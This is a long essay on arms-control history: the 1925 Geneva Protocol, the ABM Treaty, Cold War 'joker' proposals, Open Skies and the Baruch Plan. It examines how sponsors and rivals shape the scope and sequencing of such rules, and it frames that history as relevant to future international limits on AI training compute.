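# How sponsors and rivals shape the order and scope of arms-control rules, and what this means for limits on AI compute

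## How arms-control rules are negotiated and whose aims enter

In arms control, states agree to limit how many weapons they hold, which kinds they build, to whom they sell them, or how they use them. Governments have negotiated such limits in standing international bodies since the League of Nations began work in 1920, and in the United Nations since 1946. A sponsor is a state or group of states that proposes a limit. It usually faces a rival, a state that competes with the sponsor and uses the talks to protect or improve its own position. Both have aims besides the limit, and those aims help determine which weapons a rule covers, which duties come first and whether the talks produce anything. An international limit on the computing power that developers use to train advanced AI would have to go through the same kind of negotiations.

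The subject of a proposal can change during negotiation. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological weapons, came out of a conference on the arms trade. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reconstructs the talks from League of Nations minutes. Forty-four delegations took part in the conference, which opened on 4 May 1925. Three days later the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed that the new trade treaty forbid the export of poison gas. The Polish delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, immediately asked to add bacteriological weapons.

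The export ban soon ran into two problems. Burton himself had pointed out that countries with a chemical industry could go on making gas while countries without one could no longer buy it. And no one could draw up a workable list of forbidden chemicals, because armies and factories used the same compounds. The conference's military committee agreed almost unanimously that a ban on trade was worth little without a ban on use. But it thought the delegates had no instructions to agree to a ban on use, so it recommended holding a special conference later.

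Switzerland objected to the delay. On 5 June Burton proposed to settle the matter on the spot, by reusing the article against gas from a treaty that five naval powers had signed in Washington in 1922. If the conference could not act, he added, President Coolidge was ready to call another. The drafting committee then left out bacteriological weapons, and Sosnkowski made a long speech on 8 June to get them back in. Burton replied that his instructions did not cover the subject but that he accepted the addition. Nobody objected, and the signing followed on 17 June. (A short history hosted by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, credits France with suggesting the ban on use. The minutes that Zanders cites point to an Italian argument in committee, then to Switzerland and the United States.)

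### From agenda to entry into force

Someone first has to put a subject on the agenda. Poison gas reached the League of Nations' agenda against the wishes of the League's military advisers, who in 1920 had said that a ban was a question of international law and not for them to decide. Lord Robert Cecil, sitting for South Africa, raised the matter again in the Assembly the next year. States can also shape an agenda by staying away. The United States had never joined the League, but members strongly wanted it in the arms-trade treaty, so they told the drafters to avoid any clause that might make American ratification difficult.

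The next step is the negotiating mandate, the agreed text that defines what a body may negotiate and what kind of result it should work towards. In 1925 the military committee had authority to discuss only an export ban and an exemption for protective equipment. Poland and the United States both noted that a ban on use fell outside those terms, although both wanted gas dealt with. A government that dislikes a subject can likewise object that a ban falls outside the mandate, without having to argue against the ban itself.

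Then one participant writes the draft, and the others react to it. Sosnkowski nearly lost his addition at this stage because it was left out, not because it was voted down. Two powerful states can also agree on a text between themselves beforehand. Tuzmukhamedov's legal note for the United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, records that on 5 August 1971 the United States introduced a draft of that convention, and the Soviet Union and six associated states introduced a separate but identical one. The General Assembly approved the convention in December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

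Much of the fighting over a draft is about its scope, meaning which weapons, activities, actors and existing stocks the rule covers. The 1925 Protocol bans the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war between states that have joined, but it lets them keep their stockpiles. Many governments narrowed it further when they ratified it, by declaring that they would no longer be bound towards any enemy that broke it. This in effect made the Protocol a ban on using such weapons first.

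Drafters must also settle the order in which subjects come up for negotiation and the order in which agreed duties fall due. At the close of the conference, Sosnkowski complained that it had taken up the trade in arms without discussing their manufacture, and he said future talks should begin with security. The order of duties caused a bigger quarrel in 1946 over the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The two sides disagreed on whether inspection or prohibition should come first.

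A signed treaty can still fail to enter into force. France refused to ratify the 1922 Washington treaty because it disliked the clauses on submarines, so the treaty's article against gas never took effect either. The biological weapons convention needed ratification by twenty-two governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which were its depositaries, the states that keep the treaty's official papers. Any one of these three could therefore have kept it from taking effect.

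### Who votes, and how many can block

The League of Nations already had the split found in later bodies, in its case between the Council and the Assembly. The Council decided unanimously, so every state on it had a veto in practice. Zanders explains in a book chapter that in the Assembly each state had one vote, members could revise the agenda drawn up by the Secretary-General, and the press was watching. Small states did most of their work in the Assembly.

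The United Nations still has a large body that makes recommendations, the General Assembly, and a small one that can make binding decisions, the Security Council. It also has negotiating forums that work by consensus, meaning that a decision fails if any participating state objects.

| Body | Members | What a decision needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All UN members, one vote each | Two-thirds of those present and voting on important questions, which include recommendations on peace and security; otherwise a simple majority | Recommend measures, start negotiations, approve a treaty text for signature |
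| First Committee of the Assembly | The same states | Simple majority | Send draft resolutions on disarmament and security to the full Assembly |
| Security Council | Fifteen states, five of them permanent | Nine votes, with no permanent member against (procedural questions need only the nine) | Bind all UN members |
| Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | Sixty-five states | Consensus | Negotiate treaty texts |
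| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | The states that have joined it | Consensus | Add or amend protocols, which bind only the states that accept them |

The Geneva body has changed its name several times, which can make old documents confusing. It began in 1960 as the Ten-Nation Committee on Disarmament, half Western and half Soviet-aligned, and became the Eighteen-Nation Committee when eight non-aligned states joined in 1962. It was renamed the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in 1969, the Committee on Disarmament in 1979 and the Conference on Disarmament in 1984. Until 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union chaired it jointly, which helps explain how they could introduce their own text. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

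These rules give different states the power to block decisions. Any one of five states can do so in the Security Council, and any of the sixty-five members can in the Conference on Disarmament, where this includes blocking the mandate needed to begin talks. The General Assembly can outvote a state that objects, but its vote does not make that state a party to the treaty.

### What states want from a limit

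*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) groups states' aims by beliefs about what causes war. Those who blame arms manufacturers, military lobbies and the ways of thinking they promote want disarmament, meaning fewer weapons overall and weaker organisations behind them. Those who blame particular weapons want stability, so they would restrict arms that reward whoever strikes first and permit arms that make attack pointless. In the nuclear age, even missile defences count as dangerous on this view, because a state that could shoot down a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first.

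Others blame particular states for war and see arms control as a way to gain an advantage over them. They think a treaty should hold the dangerous state back and keep the others ahead, either through stricter limits on the adversary or through an equal limit on a weapon in which the adversary is stronger. Maurer argues that this view, too, rests on a theory of how to prevent war, and he warns against dismissing it as cynicism. Each theory has serious critics, and he does not think the evidence settles which is right.

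Maurer lists several ways a government can come to sign a treaty designed to give the other side an advantage. One government may trick another, or a leader in political trouble at home may need a deal. The two sides may each gain something different. In 1922 the United States got a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleships, and Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. Or the two sides may expect different things of the future.

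Maurer's main case is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would produce far better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted twelve sites. In August 1969 the first phase survived the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest and began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low number of sites. The State Department and the arms control agency also wanted a low number, because they thought missile defences were destabilising. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites a side, which suited both camps.

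The camps never agreed on the purpose of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed research and some testing, and it let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Those seeking military advantage had insisted on the withdrawal clause, and the United States announced in December 2001 that it would use it.

Rivals can also use arms-control rules to seek a shared advantage over other states. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used the main treaties of the 1960s and early 1970s to contain threats to their shared dominance. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere made it much harder for West Germany to develop a bomb, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to many more states. Agreement between two great rivals is therefore poor evidence that a rule treats everyone else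 fairly.

### Bargaining, capture and evidence of a hidden aim

Ordinary bargaining is about the terms of the limit, even when a state is openly pursuing its own interest. In 1925, Hungary asked to exempt protective equipment from the export ban because its peace treaty already forbade it to have gas weapons and it wanted to be able to defend itself. A proposal is captured when its sponsor or another party uses it for a political aim other than the limit it names. A sponsor may include a joker, a clause it expects the other side to refuse, so that it can use the refusal as propaganda. A rival may agree to sign only in exchange for a concession in an unrelated dispute.

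Seeking military advantage through arms control comes close to capture. Laird wanted a real limit on missile defences, one that would hold the Soviet Union to a level where he thought the United States was stuck anyway. This counts as hard bargaining, but it would have been capture if he had backed the proposal hoping Moscow would reject it.

Governments seldom announce such hopes, so a charge of capture needs evidence, and the best evidence is internal records. In a memo to President Nixon in May 1969, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that an agreement could fix the strategic relationship in a way that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Because the memo was private, he had no need to impress the public. But some governments have opened far more of their archives than others. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, and many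 Polish papers from the 1920s were lost in the Second World War or went to Moscow. Anyone who relies on records alone will find more hidden aims in Washington than elsewhere, largely because Washington has published more of its files.

A state's response when the other side accepts its offer is often more telling. Moscow accepted the April 1970 offer in principle, and that summer the Senate hinted that it might pay for more sites after all. Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one, and the negotiators spent most of a year on variations of that demand before Nixon and Kissinger accepted equal numbers. The retreat from the original offer shows what the Pentagon wanted from a treaty, but it doesn't show that the offer was insincere, because the prospects for funding more sites had changed in Congress and the president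 eventually signed a treaty with equal numbers.

A third kind of evidence, and the easiest to misread, is how much a proposal would restrict its own sponsor. An export ban on gas would have restricted the United States little, because it had a large chemical industry. A delegate who suspected American motives could fairly have pointed this out in May 1925. By June, though, Burton was sponsoring a ban on use, which would restrict the United States too, and this counts against the suspicion. However, the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, so it was not bound by it for fifty years. Terms that barely restrict their sponsor prove little on their own, because states naturally propose limits they can easily accept. Claims of advantage can also mislead. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban could increase American nuclear superiority, because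 the United States was better at the underground tests it permitted. He was trying to win over sceptics, so his argument is weak evidence of why President Kennedy wanted the treaty.

Accusations by other delegations deserve less weight than any of this. India's delegates to the 1925 conference reported home that the French delegation and another delegate had tried to "play to the gallery". Their report, held by the Qatar Digital Library, is good evidence of what the Indian delegates thought.

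Nobody knows for certain why Poland pressed for a ban on bacteriological weapons. Epidemics had killed hundreds of thousands of Poles, including Sosnkowski's ten-year-old daughter, and the Polish press had carried stories of Soviet germ bombs. Yet the telegram from Warsaw authorising him to sign mentioned only gas, so the idea may have been his own. Zanders thinks the most likely background is fear of a Soviet neighbour that stayed outside the talks and might one day have such weapons. If so, Poland was acting in its own interest, and it still got the other delegations to outlaw a method of warfare that they had twice left out of their drafts.

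Such mixed motives are normal. Ministries within one government want different things, as in the ABM talks, and Kissinger wanted both stability and an advantage. A self-interested proposal can also benefit the states it puts at a disadvantage. Many governments distrusted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an arrangement between the superpowers at their expense, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. The scholar Matthew Harries, whom Cameron cites, argues that enough of the others joined because having fewer nuclear states made them safer too, even though the nuclear powers had promised only to pursue disarmament, not complete it.

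## Proposals written to be refused

Nogee (1960), in *The diplomacy of disarmament*, found a joker, a clause meant to be refused, in every disarmament plan that the Soviet Union or the West had offered since 1945. Joseph Nogee, a political scientist, was reviewing fourteen years of talks that had produced many plans and almost no agreement. By his account, each plan combined the unacceptable clause with popular measures, so the sponsor could accuse a rival that refused the plan of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee returned to the subject with John Spanier in *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship* (1962).

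Much of the intended audience for these proposals was outside the negotiations. Both governments were competing for support around the world and wanted votes in the General Assembly, where even a resolution of disapproval was a propaganda defeat. They also tried to reach foreign citizens directly. The side refusing a plan had to avoid seeming to wreck the talks, and one way to do this was to accept the plan in principle but attach a condition of its own. Neither side gave up any weapons in these exchanges, so a government could propose a limit it disliked at little risk, as long as the other side refused.

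Nogee thought this explained how the two sides could keep narrowing their differences without ever reaching agreement. In 1948 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called on the great powers to cut their forces by a third. The Soviet army was by far the largest, so equal percentage cuts would have preserved its lead, and the West refused. Moscow repeated the demand for years. When it finally accepted Western troop ceilings in 1955, it also asked the West to close its bases abroad. In Nogee's reading, a sponsor could drop a joker that no longer worked because it had a new one ready.

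### The Soviet paper of 10 May 1955

The 1955 talks took place in a United Nations subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. It met in private, but its members knew that the verbatim record would eventually become public. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American arms control agency, describes considerable wavering in Moscow before the talks. In September 1954 Vyshinsky dropped the demand for an immediate, unconditional ban on nuclear weapons and agreed to work from an Anglo-French plan for disarmament in stages. Moscow returned to its old demand in February 1955 and to the Anglo-French plan in March.

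The Western governments introduced their own plan on 8 March. On 10 May the Soviet delegation accepted much of it, though not the parts on inspection.

| Issue | Western position, March and April | Soviet position, March | Soviet paper, 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | A one-third cut for all five | The Western figures |
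| Nuclear weapons | Elimination by the end of the troop cuts; Britain and France offered to ban their use once states had made 75 per cent of the cuts | Elimination at the start of the second stage of cuts | The Anglo-French compromise |
| Control body | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | One |
| Start of each stage | Inspectors already in place; the control body reports before the next stage begins | Inspectors arrive as the stage begins, on a fixed timetable | No change |
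| Inspectors' access | Whatever sites they need to see | Sites that the parties have specified | No change |

The paper also conceded the West's long-standing point that inspectors could not be sure of finding hidden nuclear weapons. To guard against surprise attack, it proposed fixed control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. It called for an end to nuclear tests, which no great power had proposed before. But it allowed only two years for the whole programme and left violations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. It also required all bases on foreign soil to close. Nogee took this to be the joker and thought it meant dissolving NATO and its counterpart in Southeast Asia.

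Western delegates were startled. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said the whole thing looked "too good to be true", and the American, James Wadsworth, was "gratified" that Moscow had accepted so many Western ideas. On the same day, however, the Western governments invited the Soviet leaders to a summit. They then moved to adjourn the subcommittee, apparently because the summit might change the terms of discussion. The Soviet delegation objected that the subcommittee should keep working so that the leaders would have the basis of an agreement at the summit, but the Western majority adjourned it on 18 May.

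At the Geneva summit in July, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented a revised version that dropped the bases clause and the two-year timetable and added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller states. The limit was obviously aimed at West Germany, which had just joined NATO and was planning an army of 500,000. In Nogee's terms, this could be one joker replacing another. It could equally have reflected a real worry, since the Soviet Union had tried hard to prevent German rearmament. The Western leaders didn't find out which, because they replied only that fixed posts were not enough to guard against surprise attack. None of them mentioned the positions their own delegates had argued for in the spring.

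### Open Skies

Instead, each Western leader brought his own inspection idea. On 21 July, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the plan at a buffet that evening, saying it would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. Bulganin made the refusal public on 4 August.

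*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) uses American diplomatic records to trace how Eisenhower came to offer mutual overflights. He had not wanted a summit, but by the spring of 1955 he could no longer resist allied and public pressure for one. He relied on nuclear weapons as an affordable way to deter the Soviet army, and he feared that disarmament talks would reduce the American lead. In February he told the National Security Council that disarmament reminded him of Carthage, which gave up its arms on a Roman promise and was then attacked. The idea of mutual overflights came from a panel of eleven specialists who spent six days in June looking for ways to exploit the Soviet bloc's weaknesses.

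Eisenhower told the British prime minister over breakfast the day before the speech that the United States had little to lose from overflights, because Moscow already knew where the American installations were. At lunch he asked Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and an old wartime colleague, about inspecting airfields and missile factories. Zhukov agreed in principle, but Eisenhower had not mentioned inspection from the air. McDonnell suspects he wanted to make the Soviet side reject something it had seemed to favour.

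McDonnell still considers the offer sincere, with good reason. Acceptance would have given the United States photographs of Soviet bases, which its planners badly wanted for nuclear targeting, and refusal would have made Moscow look obstructive. Eisenhower would have gained either way, so he did not need a refusal. On 30 August his government submitted a written plan for carrying out the idea, which Bulganin rejected in September.

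Khrushchev's objection was also reasonable. Secrecy was a military asset that the Soviet Union had and the United States largely lacked, and the plan did not cover the territory of America's NATO allies. The Soviet refusal was not final, and ordinary bargaining over scope followed, with each side trying to see more of the other's territory and bases than it showed of its own. In November 1956 Moscow offered to allow aerial photography within 800 kilometres of the line between the two alliances in Europe, a zone that included much of NATO's defences and little Soviet territory. In April 1957 the United States asked to move the zone eastwards and add another in the Far East. Moscow agreed in principle, then redrew both zones to include more American bases.

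### The American reservation

When the subcommittee met again, the United States withdrew its support from its own earlier proposals. On 6 September 1955 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit, neither disowning nor reaffirming them. He explained that advances in weapons might have made much of the earlier discussion of inspection out of date. He and the other Western delegates called for more research into the problem of hidden weapons, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged in its May paper.

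Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, offers a different explanation. He finds that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, and concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. In game theory terms, he classifies the 1955 talks as deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both disarmed, but each is tempted to cheat. In deadlock, at least one player prefers continued arming to an agreement that both would keep, so reassurance and better inspection cannot produce a deal. Evangelista stresses domestic pressure for arms and the coalitions inside each government more than the misperceptions of individual leaders.

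The inspection problem was real, but it doesn't explain the timing very well. According to Nogee, the stockpiles had grown too large for reliable accounting by the early 1950s, yet in March 1955 the West was still proposing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The most important change in the talks between March and September was that the Soviet Union accepted much of the plan.

This does not make the March plan a joker. American delegates were quite possibly repeating inherited positions that nobody in the new administration had decided to carry out, though Moscow would have had trouble telling this apart from bad faith. The American troop ceilings dated from 1952, under President Truman. On 19 March 1955, eleven days after the Western plan appeared, Eisenhower appointed Stassen to rethink the whole policy, and the review lasted until November 1956. The United States and Canada had also held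 back from endorsing the Anglo-French compromise until they heard Moscow's response.

Some of the best evidence that the Soviet move was sincere is what Moscow did after the reservation. Its diplomats complained loudly in the subcommittee, but Clemens and Griffiths found that Soviet newspapers and magazines hardly used the story. The journal of the Cominform, the organisation linking the Communist parties, barely mentioned it, and then only in late November and December. A government that had written the May paper to embarrass the West would surely have publicised its success more. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow kept quiet to avoid alienating moderate Western politicians, whom it hoped to win over to a softer policy. That aim was also political, but a real agreement would have served it.

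In March 1956 Moscow also moved closer to the Western demand for inspectors in advance. It proposed a control body that would start work a month before the first troop cuts, with access to military units, bases and conventional arms factories. However, the plan no longer included the elimination of nuclear weapons. The evidence that Moscow was willing to negotiate seems strong, but whether Soviet officials would have let the inspectors do their job is unknown.

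### General and complete disarmament

On 18 September 1959 Khrushchev told the General Assembly that all states should disarm completely within four years. They would give up their armies, navies, air forces, nuclear weapons and missiles, and even their war ministries and military schools. Diplomats called this general and complete disarmament. In a declaration of November 1956, the Soviet Union had already looked forward to a world in which states kept only police forces and border guards.

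The day before Khrushchev's speech, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had presented the Assembly with a three-stage plan that included an end to nuclear tests, a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons, and an international peace force. Nogee records that the publicity around the speech drew attention away from Lloyd's plan. A very broad proposal can have this effect even if it contains no clause that the other side must refuse. It makes smaller measures look timid and puts off the hard questions. Khrushchev promised an international control body, but he wanted to arrange strict control only after the parties had agreed to disarm.

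Still, in case the West refused the plan, he offered a package of partial measures, including a test ban, an inspection zone in Europe and an agreement on surprise attack. He also said that the paper of 10 May 1955 remained a good basis for agreement. In January 1960 he announced a unilateral cut in Soviet forces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he only wanted applause. The plan drew attention away from Lloyd's, but there is little evidence that he designed it to do so.

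### Telling a joker from a real objection

Nogee admitted that some jokers may have been bargaining points and that others may have come from unsettled disputes inside a government, but he said they prevented agreement all the same. That effect doesn't show intent, which the idea of a joker depends on. Any plan that fails will contain something that somebody refused, so a rule that every plan has a joker is almost impossible to disprove.

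The refusal of the bases clause is weak evidence that Moscow wrote it to be refused. The United States did not yet have enough long-range missiles to do without bases abroad, so it could hardly agree to close them. But those bases also put hostile forces near Soviet borders. Moscow may have included the clause because it was unacceptable to the United States, because closing the bases would have made the Soviet Union safer, or for both reasons.

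Moscow also treated Western demands for inspection as, in effect, a joker. Washington thought a limit without inspectors would invite cheating. But at a 1958 conference on surprise attack, the Soviet delegate Vasily Kuznetsov charged that the West was using control to collect military secrets. A Soviet statement the following year said that "inflated control requirements" amounted to blocking any solution. These accusations were useful propaganda whether or not they were true. Nogee accepted that Soviet fears for the country's secrecy were justified, but he judged the joker pattern clearer in Soviet proposals than in Western ones because he thought Moscow was more opposed to inspected disarmament. He was writing from published documents, which are a poor guide to intent.

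Delegates' instructions for what to do if the other side accepted would be better evidence. Forecasts of the rival's answer and military studies of whether the country needed the disputed clause would also help. Plans for carrying out the agreement would be especially useful, since a government that expects and wants a refusal has little reason to draw them up.

Many of the American papers from 1955 are open. Evangelista cites records of National Security Council meetings on 19 May and 30 June, a Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum of 16 June, and a memorandum of 28 June from the secretary of defence to Eisenhower. The secretary's memorandum was still largely secret in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989. His Soviet sources include Khrushchev's taped reminiscences, a defector's memoir and the diary of a Yugoslav diplomat in Moscow. These are weaker evidence than minutes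 from the time, so his finding about Washington is better supported than any finding about Moscow could be.

A rival can test whether a proposal is sincere by accepting it, without waiting for the archives to open. Moscow did so in May 1955, and within four months the United States had stepped back from its own terms. In 1956, Soviet delegates pressed for the old Western ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million troops, and the United States again stepped back, raising its figure to 2.5 million. Stassen argued that the lower figure had belonged to a set of conditions that Moscow rejected. He had a point, since Moscow had accepted only part of the package.

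Real talks can also follow when a rival accepts a demand that was made as a bluff. The West had long said that it could not stop nuclear tests without inspection, and on 14 June 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to control posts on its territory. The United States accepted in principle, then demanded an inspected halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons as well. Nogee calls this condition the American joker. In March 1958 Moscow announced a halt to its own tests, just after finishing a series and just before an American one. A month later Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower, in a memorandum quoted by McDonnell, that insisting on the freedom to test "shields the Soviet Union from pressure" to accept American proposals. Formal talks on a test ban opened that October, and early in 1959 the United States dropped its demand for a production halt.

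## The order of obligations: inspection first or prohibition first

Two governments that both want a limit can still fail to agree on one, because whichever acts first gives something up, perhaps irreversibly, before it knows whether the other will follow. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had a secret programme to build them. Each government wanted an order that put most of the early risk on the other. Washington wanted international control to be working before it gave up its bombs, while Moscow wanted the bombs banned before it accepted any control.

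### The American stages

In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, sent Secretary of State James Byrnes a three-stage plan (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). In the first stage, a United Nations agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would get free access to basic research. In the second, inspectors would start work while governments gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants, and finally their most secret know-how. Only then would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Both sides would have given up fairly little in the first stage, so the United States could have used it to test whether Moscow would cooperate.

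For the years before the last stage, Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested announcing that the United States would store its new bomb material in bars and not assemble it into bombs. (General Leslie Groves was in charge of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme.) Once an inspection system was working, international inspectors could check the bars. The United States would lose only the ability to use the material at short notice. The American stockpile went on growing, from about seven bombs in January 1946 to 13 at the end of 1947.

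In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky loosened the order so that the parties could start one stage before finishing the previous one. A dispute over whether a stage was complete would no longer halt the whole plan, but the United States might have to share know-how before it was sure that inspection worked. Byrnes took the plan to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow but left key passages on stages out of the text he presented. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

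Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, for a detailed policy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 put the authority's control of raw materials first, because nothing else would work without it. Most other steps could come sooner or later without harming the system. The consultants thought the timing of these steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the controls, so they left it to negotiation.

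The consultants also told American readers that the bomb factories would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They wanted the plan to end with plants spread across several countries, so that a later breakdown would give no country a lead. Until then the United States would keep its lead, and the consultants set no date for it to stop making bombs.

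Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch made his own changes before presenting it on 14 June 1946. His version started with a survey of Soviet resources, with no matching American disclosure at that point. It also promised certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the opening survey as a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have stopped partway, having learned Soviet secrets and kept its own bombs.

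Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made much the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards: the Americans didn't know how far its research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. He argued that Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both and then wait for Washington to decide whether to continue.

The survey did have a practical justification. An authority that did not know where the uranium was could hardly detect secret mining, which is why Oppenheimer's group had put raw materials first. But the same survey could have given American bombers a list of targets. Several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the United States could have carried out an effective strike, partly because it had little intelligence on where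 to aim. An early survey would have supplied some of that intelligence.

### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June with a draft convention. A cable that the Australian UN delegation sent home that evening lists its three main duties. The parties would promise not to use atomic weapons, to forbid making or keeping them, and to destroy all stocks within three months of signature. Zaidi and Dafoe count the three months from the treaty's entry into force, which would have been safer for Washington because the United States would not have had to disarm while others were still deciding whether to ratify. A newspaper report of Gromyko's speech, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that each state would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations.

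Gromyko also proposed two committees. One would organise the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the sources of raw materials. The other would study how to police production and punish violators. Moscow had therefore not ruled out control, but the US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, records that Gromyko wanted enforcement measures only after the ban was in operation.

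| Plan | What comes first | When the bombs go | Who is more exposed early on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Scientific exchange, then inspection | Last stage | Neither side by much |
| Cohen-Pasvolsky, December 1945 | The same, but stages can overlap | Last stage | The United States, somewhat more than under Bush |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | International control of raw materials | At the end, on a schedule left to negotiation | The Soviet Union |
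| Baruch, June 1946 | Survey of Soviet resources | Once control is working | The Soviet Union |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Ban on use, production and possession | Within three months | The United States |

Gromyko argued that if all countries wanted atomic energy only for the good of mankind, they had no reason to stockpile bombs. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to another newspaper report, *Soviet's Proposal*. In a private committee meeting at the end of July, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because no inspection could guarantee peace. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he also denied wanting to leave punishment entirely to national governments, since the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary.

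The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy. It would have promised not to build any, and at first nobody could have checked. The United States would have lost the weapon it was relying on to offset the Soviet army while its own forces went home. But after destroying its seven or so bombs, its scientists would still have known how to make more. Hardly anyone in Washington could weigh the exchange this way, because the size of the stockpile was secret even from most of the government. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, and Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.

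Estimates of how long the monopoly would last also affected how much Washington thought it would lose by disarming early. Bush and his colleague James Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually said twenty, and Truman believed him. On Groves's estimate, early disarmament would mean giving up two decades of superiority. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

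### The veto and the vote of December 1946

The Soviet Union had defended its veto even before Baruch took the job. At the foreign ministers' meeting of December 1945, it accepted the American proposal for a commission on atomic energy but insisted that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where it had a veto. Most members of the General Assembly, the Department of Energy notes, leaned towards the United States.

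Baruch then made abolishing the veto on punishment one of his main demands. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the other parties would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, so a veto in the Council would make little difference. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant.

They are probably right about punishment, but voting rules mattered more for the stages. On 5 December Baruch submitted a text, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Under it, the Atomic Energy Commission would have supervised the transition and decided when each stage was complete. The Commission had twelve members, and the Soviet Union could count on only one of the others, Poland. A majority friendly to Washington could have repeatedly judged the Soviet stages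 incomplete while the Americans kept their bombs.

Baruch wanted the Commission to approve his text at once. TIME reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with his inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil supported an immediate vote. He gave way and accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the text back to a working committee. The amendment passed ten to none. Poland abstained, and Gromyko announced that he was not taking part.

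The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the report itself on 30 or 31 December, depending on the account. The vote was again ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, names the Commission. The draft of the Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) is dated 30 December. The Soviet delegation said it had abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

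The Soviet Union could not veto the report in the Commission but could veto action on it in the Council. The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress. In May 1948 the Commission reported that it was deadlocked.

### Propaganda and other causes

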